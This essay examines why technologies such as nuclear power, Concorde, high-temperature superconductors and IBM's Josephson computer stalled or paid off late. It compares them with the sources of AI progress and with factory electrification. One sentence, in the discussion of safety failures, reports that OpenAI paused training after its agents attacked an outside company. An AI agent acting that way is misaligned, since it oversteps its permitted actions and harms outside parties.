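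In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) objected that researchers had generalised from two countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that costs had risen much more slowly in many places than in the United States, and had sometimes fallen, and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Their strongest example was South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the reactors.

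In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) defended their earlier work on the United States and France. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to have fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility, without an independent audit. They also objected to leaving out interest, which adds up when a reactor takes ten years to build.

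China has since become another exception to rising reactor costs. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been roughly stable since. Chinese firms learned to make parts that the country used to import, some at half the price, and they finish a reactor in five or six years. Lovering and colleagues were therefore right that costs need not rise. But replacing imports saves money only once, and twenty years of level costs is a poor result when most manufactured goods get cheaper as producers gain experience.

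### Supersonic airliners

Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, flew at twice the speed of sound, as its designers intended, and carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. When it first flew, in 1969, 16 airlines held options to buy 74 of them. Only the state airlines of Britain and France took it, and the manufacturers built 20, six of them for development. The Soviet equivalent, the Tupolev Tu-144, stopped carrying passengers in 1978.

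Any aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people below hear as a boom along the whole route. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which limited Concorde mostly to ocean crossings. It also had only about 100 seats and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Few were sold, so its makers had no money or reason to build an improved version, and they never began the refinement that might have made it cheaper.

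The ban on supersonic flight over land may now end. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that in June the Federal Aviation Administration proposed allowing such flights if the boom's pressure on the ground stays within 0.11 pounds per square foot. The pressure from Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot.

### High-temperature superconductors

The 90-kelvin superconductor of 1987 mattered commercially because cheap liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin, could cool it. Earlier superconductors needed expensive liquid helium, which boils at about 4 kelvin.

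But users cared about more than temperature. The new materials are brittle ceramics made of many small crystals, and current passes badly between crystals that are misaligned. To make usable wire, manufacturers had to learn to lay down a thin film of almost perfectly aligned crystals on long metal tapes. The temperature record had quadrupled in two years, but the cost of a kilometre of good wire fell far more slowly. In 2008 a utility on Long Island connected the first high-temperature superconducting cable to work at transmission voltage in a commercial grid. It was 600 metres long. Most hospital scanners still use the older metal superconductors and liquid helium, because the metals are easy to draw into wire.

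### IBM's superconducting computer

IBM tried twice to build a computer from superconductors. The first attempt used a switch called the cryotron and employed about 100 people by the end of 1956. It ended in 1965 because the company could not reliably make circuits with many cryotrons, according to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012).

The later attempt relied on the Josephson junction, a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons would cross such a layer without resistance, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1973. By 1966 Juri Matisoo at IBM had made a junction that switched in less than a billionth of a second. According to Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*, the project grew to about 125 people and $20 million a year. The National Security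 Agency, which wanted a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes, paid about a quarter.

In 1980 IBM asked a committee how the junctions would compare with silicon over the next 15 years. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. It also found that silicon had improved more than anyone expected when the project began. A lead of that size does not last long against a competitor that keeps improving. If each generation of silicon is 40% faster than the one before, three generations multiply its speed by

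1.4³ ≈ 2.7,

which removes nearly all of a threefold advantage. (The 40% comes from the scaling rule for MOSFETs. IBM was comparing its junctions with another type of transistor, so this is only a rough guide.)

Twelve of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the project at the end of 1980, but IBM's director of research gave it a new manager and two more years. The engineers could not fully fix a fault that sometimes kept a switch from resetting, and they struggled to shrink the memory cells. IBM cancelled the project in September 1983. A Japanese government programme reached the same conclusion in 1989.

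This technology looked very promising at the time. It had prize-winning physics behind it, a working device and the support of the largest computer company in the world. In 1975 Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist later known for his scepticism about rivals to the transistor, considered it "the most likely candidate" for the logic of a much faster computer.

### AI's own false starts

AI has stalled before. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns, and newspapers reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk and reproduce itself. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but researchers had no widely used method for training them until the 1980s. By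 then companies were investing in expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. One checked customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it millions of dollars a year. It eventually contained about 10,000 rules, and programmers had to keep revising them as the products changed. The market for such systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Neural networks recovered after a stall that lasted decades, and they are the basis of today's AI.

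### When one change disturbs many parts

Expert systems became harder to improve as they grew, because a new rule could interfere with old ones. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2011, built a mathematical model of this problem. The model represents a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing any component affects *d* components, including itself. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

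1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that component and the others it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

The simplest case is a single component whose cost, *c*, lies between 0 and 1. A random new cost between 0 and 1 has a probability *c* of being lower, and if it is lower, it saves *c*/2 on average. The expected saving from one attempt is therefore

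*c* × *c*/2 = *c*²/2.

As the cost falls, improvements become rarer and smaller. The cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts halves the cost.

When *d* components have to change together, their new costs must be low at the same time. The probability of that shrinks in proportion to *c*^*d*, and the expected saving in proportion to *c*^(*d*+1). The result, after many attempts, is

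cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/*d*).

This is Wright's law with the number of attempts in place of cumulative output and an exponent that depends on the design. (The full formula also has a term for how hard each component is to improve, which is set to one here.) If each change affects three components, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 21%, close to the typical learning curve, and halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. If each change affects ten components, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by only 7%, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

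The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A product with a million parts can improve quickly if engineers can change a few at a time. When some components are tied to more parts than others, the one that can change only along with many others improves most slowly and eventually makes up most of the total cost. The total cost then stays flat for long periods and occasionally drops suddenly.

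The model still needs testing. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect each other with the learning rates of real technologies, but they did not do so. The model also assumes a random search, whereas real engineers use what they know and can redesign a product so that its parts interact less. A more serious problem for the nuclear case is that costs in the model can only stay the same or fall. The model can help explain why reactor builders learned so slowly, but not why their costs rose. That rise must have come from changing rules and designs and from conditions at each site.

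### What the long runs had

Five conditions seem to separate technologies that go through long periods of refinement from those that stall. One is how many parts each change disturbs, and another is how far the technology is from physical limits. Transistors could shrink for decades before leakage became a serious problem, while an airliner meets higher drag and creates a sonic boom as soon as it passes the speed of sound.

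Small units help because engineers can try changes often. Koomey and colleagues contrast nuclear reactors with solar panels and wind turbines. Crews build reactors on site, and utilities tried to make them cheaper by making them bigger, while panels and turbines get cheaper through mass production. Early customers matter because they pay for the next version. Hearing aid buyers put up with expensive, imperfect transistors, but the Josephson computer project never had a product to sell.

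Strict safety requirements make each change in nuclear power slower and more expensive, but their role in its stall is easy to overstate. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American nuclear project cancellations came before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

None of these conditions alone determines whether an invention stalls. Early steam engines were large and built a few at a time, yet they improved for 130 years. French reactors had a guaranteed customer and still became more expensive.

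Current AI meets some of these five conditions much better than others. The table adds a sixth, electricity supply, because AI needs so much of it.

| Condition | Current AI | Does it favour a long run? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from physical limits | No theory gives a ceiling, as Carnot's does for heat engines | Unknown |
| Small units, tried often | Small experiments are fast and copies are cheap, but the largest training runs are few and costly | Mostly yes |
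| Early paying customers | People and firms already pay for imperfect models | Yes |
| Safety requirements | More capable models can do more damage when they fail | No |
| Parts disturbed by each change | Chips and software can improve separately, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour on any task | Mixed |
| Electricity supply | Data centres need a lot of new generating capacity | No |

AI's greatest advantage over the nuclear industry is probably that its improvements are easy to copy. A better way to build a reactor has to work again at every site, with a new crew. Once a developer has trained a better model, it can give every customer the same one, although running it still takes computing power. AI researchers can also test many ideas on small models in the time it takes to pour the foundations of a power station.

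The largest training runs are more like power stations, because only a few companies can afford them and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If each equal step in performance takes ten times the resources of the last, as Altman's rough formula implies, each full-scale trial will put more money at risk. Revenue can fund these trials, as it did for new generations of chips, but only while customers will pay enough for each improvement to cover the higher cost.

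Safety failures could slow AI down by reducing the number of trials. OpenAI has already paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked an outside company. Safety failures could also add work to each change, because a developer that retrains a model to remove one fault has to check that the retraining has not introduced others.

Electricity is the hardest of AI's inputs to expand quickly. Power stations and transmission lines are large, need permits and take years to build on site. Liu and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now investing in nuclear power for their data centres. AI companies are therefore relying partly on a technology that has often become more expensive as builders gained experience.

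## Has AI advanced through a few breakthroughs or through steady refinement?

A few inventions probably account for most of the improvement in language models' algorithms, but their benefits arrived gradually, as developers trained larger models on more and better data. AI's overall progress therefore looks steady, as the transistor's did. The transformer's lead over older designs seems to widen as developers use more computing power, so the gains from a single 2017 idea can look like the result of years of continual invention.

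### The inputs

Developers can improve a language model by training it with more compute, finding better algorithms (the network's design and training method), or using better data. They can also let the finished model do more computing before it answers, usually by writing out a long series of intermediate steps.

Researchers often combine the training inputs in one figure:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

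If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is threefold, and a developer that keeps spending the same amount has in effect tripled its budget. Most researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, although better data can produce it too.

Compute has contributed more than efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Another estimate it cites is that compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude in a decade, while efficiency added a little over four. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every tenfold gain equally, efficiency supplied slightly less than 40% of the total.

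### From AlexNet to agents

Accounts of modern AI usually start in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-labelling network that AI Impacts did not count as a discontinuity. Its design descended from networks of the 1980s, but its makers built a bigger network and trained it on graphics chips with more than a million labelled photographs. Gundlach and colleagues recount that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the compute.

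When researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, language models mostly relied on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can compare each word directly with every earlier one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for transformers, which describe how the error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. Developers could then estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it.

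The resulting models could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. In 2021 researchers at Google trained one on written instructions, and OpenAI soon added training on people's ratings of a model's answers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, came out of that work.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Since 2025 developers have used similar methods to train agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or code editor.

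The transformer and reasoning training both fit the definition of a breakthrough, because each opened a new line of improvement. Instruction training is closer to a refinement, even though it brought AI most of its users. The scaling laws are hard to classify, because they added no new method but gave investors a reason to pay for the compute behind much of the later progress.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

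Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance, with efficiency doubling about every eight months. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results, which measures the total gain but doesn't identify the inventions behind it. Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran experiments to identify those inventions.

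The experiments started with small models and tested one change at a time, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers) or a different way of marking the order of words. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes, including the step from an LSTM to a transformer, improved it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly duplicate each other. Published estimates for improvements that the experiments did not test, including better data, bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times too small.

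The missing factor could come from improvements that are worth more in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. They measured how far each model's prediction error exceeded the lowest possible error, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. For both designs the excess follows a power law:

excess error = *A* × (compute)^(−*α*).

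The exponent *α* sets how fast the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The transformer raised the exponent, and refinements since then have hardly changed it.

The difference between 0.067 and 0.089 looks slight, but it compounds. Let *L* be the compute an LSTM needs to match a 2017-style transformer trained with compute *C*. Setting their errors equal gives

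39.7 × *L*^(−0.067) = 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089),

where 39.7 and 74.9 are the fitted values of *A*. Solving for *L* shows that it grows in proportion to *C*^(0.089/0.067), or about *C*^1.33. The transformer's advantage is *L* ÷ *C*, which therefore grows as *C*^0.33, and

10^0.33 ≈ 2.1.

The transformer's lead over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, even without further invention. The estimated lead is about 14-fold at 10^16 operations and 1,400-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

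A plausible reason is that an LSTM must compress everything it has read into its fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back at the original words. The transformer can also process all the words of a training text at once, so training can make efficient use of thousands of chips. This saves time without reducing the number of operations, so the benefit isn't included in the figures.

A correction to Kaplan's scaling laws also grew in value with scale. The laws implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Following Kaplan's advice did little harm in models of the size his team had tested, but it wasted more and more compute in larger ones.

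Extrapolated to 2023, the move from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule comes to 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction to 3.7-fold, and everything else to 2.6-fold. Multiplied together before rounding, they make 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. The estimate of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times the estimate of 3,360. Better data, many small inventions or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

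The largest model in the experiments behind these figures had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than a large commercial model, and the final runs took only three days on eight chips. Giving his own views in the Epoch AI newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects that applying the results to large models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Kaplan's laws were wrong partly because his team relied on small models, and the same could happen here. If the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total becomes 485 or almost 36,000, even with the curves fixed to the measurements at 10^16 operations. The two big changes supply most of the gain in either case. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs at scale, though, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

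If the result holds, it shows how one invention can produce a smooth trend. Gundlach and colleagues compared the same sequence of ever larger transformers with two older designs. The larger transformers' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the figures, puts the improvement between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold, compared with 155-fold if developers had never gone beyond 10^18 operations.

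Whether the transformer's gain counts as breakthrough or refinement depends on how we classify the benefits of scale. Enos's study of oil refining treated the savings from larger refineries as improvements to an existing process. By his method, most of the transformer's gain would count as refinement. Gundlach and colleagues instead credit it to the invention that made the larger scale worthwhile. Their method implies that if compute stops growing, much of the progress in algorithms may stop too, however many researchers remain at work.

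### Better data

Studies that include data attribute a large share of the gains to it. In the same newsletter post, Ho notes that GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, are not very different in design, even though his best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year implies that the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the progress researchers have credited to algorithms came from better training text.

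In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.

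All their recipes used transformers, so the experiment could not measure what the transformer contributed. But it supports Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later changes to the recipe added little. Updating the text and the recipe together raised efficiency only about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

Work on data, such as better filters, better extraction of text and a better mix of sources, looks much like the minor changes Hollander found in DuPont's rayon plants. It may also run into limits. Patel and Han point out that nobody can keep filtering the same web pages forever, and that large models have room for mediocre text, so filtering may help them less. They also think measures of efficiency understate the value of better training recipes, because many of these exist to stop enormous training runs from failing.

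Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a broader view by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and chose the values that best fit

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty))),

where *s* depends on the benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. To separate compute from everything else, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used the same data and methods at several sizes, so any difference in capability came from compute.

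Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. With compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the leading models, so algorithms and data together account for a little over half of the progress. This estimate is very uncertain, as the three families give anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the total. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

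| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same years, rebuilt from individual changes | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, mostly recent models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho's personal best guess | All training, including for reasoning | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

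Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A model can become much better at answering exam questions while barely improving at predicting ordinary web text, and developers now choose data with exam questions and coding tasks in mind.

### Did reasoning models change the slope?

Epoch AI uses the method of Ho and colleagues for its Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If reasoning models were a full breakthrough, the index should rise faster after September 2024, as the temperature record for superconductors did after researchers discovered the new ceramics.

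| Released | Model | Score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | No |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | No |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | Yes |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | No |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | Yes |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Yes |

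AI progress appears to have more than doubled in speed with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the best non-reasoning models up to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep.

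The jump itself was small. In September 2024, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above its line for other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts would not have counted this as a discontinuity, because its threshold was ten years of progress. The change in slope matters far more, and within two years it had added more points than the jump.

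The size and timing of that change are less certain. GPT-4 was exceptionally good when it appeared, and no other model took the lead for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A trend that starts from such a high point will look flat. The index rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Over the next ten and a half months, non-reasoning models alone gained 10 points, or about 11 a year, which is much closer to the rate of the reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a rise of about 8 points a year before the change when the data are extended back to 2021, although it describes the early scores as very uncertain.

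Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold acceleration at the same date, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none.

In 2024, developers simultaneously used more reinforcement learning, let models compute for longer before answering, and paid more attention to mathematics and programming. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover those subjects, where a computer can easily check the answer. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

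Figures from OpenAI support the view that the source of progress shifted. The company has published a chart of its models' perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. The chart calls for some caution because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and tested the models on only a small amount of text.

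Reasoning models probably sped up progress, but by less than the contrast between 6 and 14 points suggests, and the faster progress may have begun slightly earlier. They may also have depended on earlier scaling. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen, and Millidge notes that language models first had to become good enough to produce them. The same training would probably have achieved very little on GPT-2.

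The trend has not slowed since. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Epoch's line for reasoning models, fitted before GPT-6 Astra, predicted about 168 for that month, and 174 is the top of its 90% range. One high score is weak evidence of another acceleration, and scores from different editions are not strictly comparable because Epoch has changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A single score also hides differences between models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

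### Transistor or vacuum tube?

The vacuum tube also improved for decades. It made radio, long-distance telephony and the first electronic computers possible, and then the transistor replaced it. Some prominent researchers expect the same to happen to the transformer, or at least to the way developers now train it.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence on their own. He says that predicting text cannot teach a system how the physical world works, and that a machine with human-level intelligence would need to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, then use it to plan.

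One of his older arguments is mathematical. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each token, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. But reasoning models often correct their own earlier mistakes, and agents can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours, so the argument is weaker now than when he made it. His claim about learning from the physical world does not depend on this calculation.

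Ilya Sutskever sees limits to scaling as an insider, having co-authored AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. He now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five an age of scaling, and said that research was now becoming central again. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do. A model may win programming contests and then make mistakes in ordinary work that no comparable human programmer would make. He expected existing methods to keep improving for a while, but not to produce a system that generalises as people do.

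People who favour scaling reply that the same basic design has already accommodated instruction training, reasoning and tool use, and that predictions of stalled progress have repeatedly been wrong. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, which judged that developers could probably overcome each of the compute, electric power and data bottlenecks that training might face before 2030. The long flat stretch in OpenAI's perplexity figures fits Sutskever's view that simple scaling was running out, but the improvement since GPT-5.3 suggests that it had further to go.

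The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a sharper test because its designers built it to keep models from relying on their training data. It consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, where a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The best models failed almost completely when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, but newer models did much better over the following months.

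This counts against the claim that current methods cannot cope with new situations. The leading companies publish little about their designs, so outsiders can only presume that the newer models are still transformers. But there was no publicly known breakthrough on the scale of the transformer between the models that failed in March and the newer ones.

The result only partly answers Sutskever's complaint, because ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a finished model can work out a new game, not how much training it needed to gain that ability. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and thinks developers have mostly given them far more and better data. If that is right, AI can keep improving wherever developers can supply examples or automatic checks, but progress will be harder in work where both are scarce.

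Even if the transformer turns out to need replacing, as the vacuum tube did, progress need not pause while researchers look for a successor. A new network design would use the same chips and data and much of the same training software, just as the MOSFET used the junction transistor's materials and methods.

The next AI breakthrough could be harder to recognise. In the smallest comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, and they raise the possibility that some designs do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Fairchild could try the planar process on its own production line despite the poor early yield. Testing such an AI design would take a full-scale training run, and the few companies that can afford one have good reason to spend the money on a larger transformer instead.

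## Why did the economic payoff come decades later, and is AI's coming sooner?

American factories first used electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Steam engines and computers also took decades to clearly raise national productivity. Part of the delay was because the technologies were expensive or inefficient at first. Much of the rest was the time users needed to rebuild or reorganise their workplaces to get the full benefit. AI has spread through workplaces much faster than electric power did, but there is still little evidence that it has raised national productivity.

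### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove every machine. It turned steel or iron shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The whole network turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. A large plant could have thousands of drip oilers, which operators filled every day.

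When factory owners first bought large electric motors, they used them to turn the same shafts that steam engines had turned. In the 1890s a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in its basement, near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The change was worthwhile because the mill could now use power from a dam some distance upriver. But the looms, belts, shafts and workers stayed where they were.

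Some firms then divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large plant to do this, with 43 motors. A department with no work could stop its machines while the others kept running. Architects also had more freedom, because the shafts in different parts of a building no longer had to connect. In 1897 a bicycle maker in Connecticut built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from one engine.

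This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. That sounds impressive, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a factory's products. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was

0.25 × 3% = 0.75%

of total cost. A manufacturer who thought of electricity only as a cheaper way to turn shafts had little reason to hurry.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the overhead shafts disappeared. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could move heavy parts anywhere in the building because no belts were in the way, and the roof could have skylights. A breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds that unit drive made single-storey factories practical.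 These were cheaper to build because their walls did not have to support heavy shafts, and materials moved through them faster.

In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, summarised reports from factories that had adopted electric drive. He said output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Crocker had co-founded an electric motor company, and satisfied customers were the most likely to send in reports, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But even a 5% gain would have been worth several times the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

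### Why the factories waited

Some engineers saw the advantages of unit drive by 1901, but most factories took another twenty years to adopt it. One reason was that it needed much more motor capacity. A motor driving a group of machines could be sized for their average load, because the machines rarely needed full power at the same moment. With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, which had to handle that machine's peak load, so the total capacity was often five to seven times as large. The machines also had to change, because toolmakers had designed them to run from belts. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but according to Devine, a 1928 textbook still described only a trend in that direction.

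Factories also needed cheap power. In 1909, 64% of their motor capacity ran on electricity they generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities, as large power stations and long-distance transmission made purchased power cheaper. Some utilities supplied advice along with the power. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them without charge, because switching did not automatically make customers more productive.

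David and Wright think factories were slow to adopt electricity before the 1920s largely because of the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Owners had already paid for the old building and its shafts, so it often made sense to wait until a new factory was enough of an improvement to justify abandoning them. One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to drive its line shafts until 1962.

Devine's figures show how late the gains came. The productivity columns are indexes in which 1879 is 100.

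| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the share of factory machinery driven by electric motors more than doubled, yet output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half in that decade. This increase is roughly what one would expect if the new factories used less building space and machinery to make the same goods, and cheaper power alone can't easily explain it.

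### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

Labor became more expensive in the 1920s, while American factories were electrifying. World War I and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year. David and Wright report that the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers.

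David and Wright nevertheless give electricity much of the credit, because the improvement was so widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. The productivity of capital also rose most in the industries that electrified most. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad growth like this to yeast, and scattered growth with unrelated causes to mushrooms. He found that growth in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s was mostly the scattered kind.

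But higher wages also affected every industry, so we can't separate the two causes from this pattern. Britain offers a partial test. Its factories electrified later than America's but quickly caught up, using electric power to about the same extent by the end of the 1930s. Productivity also rose in Britain, but by much less. The figures below are for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

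| | Before the First World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
| American manufacturing | 0.7% a year (1889–1909) | 5.3% a year (1919–1929) |
| British manufacturing | 0.6% a year (before 1914) | 1.9% a year (1924–1937) |

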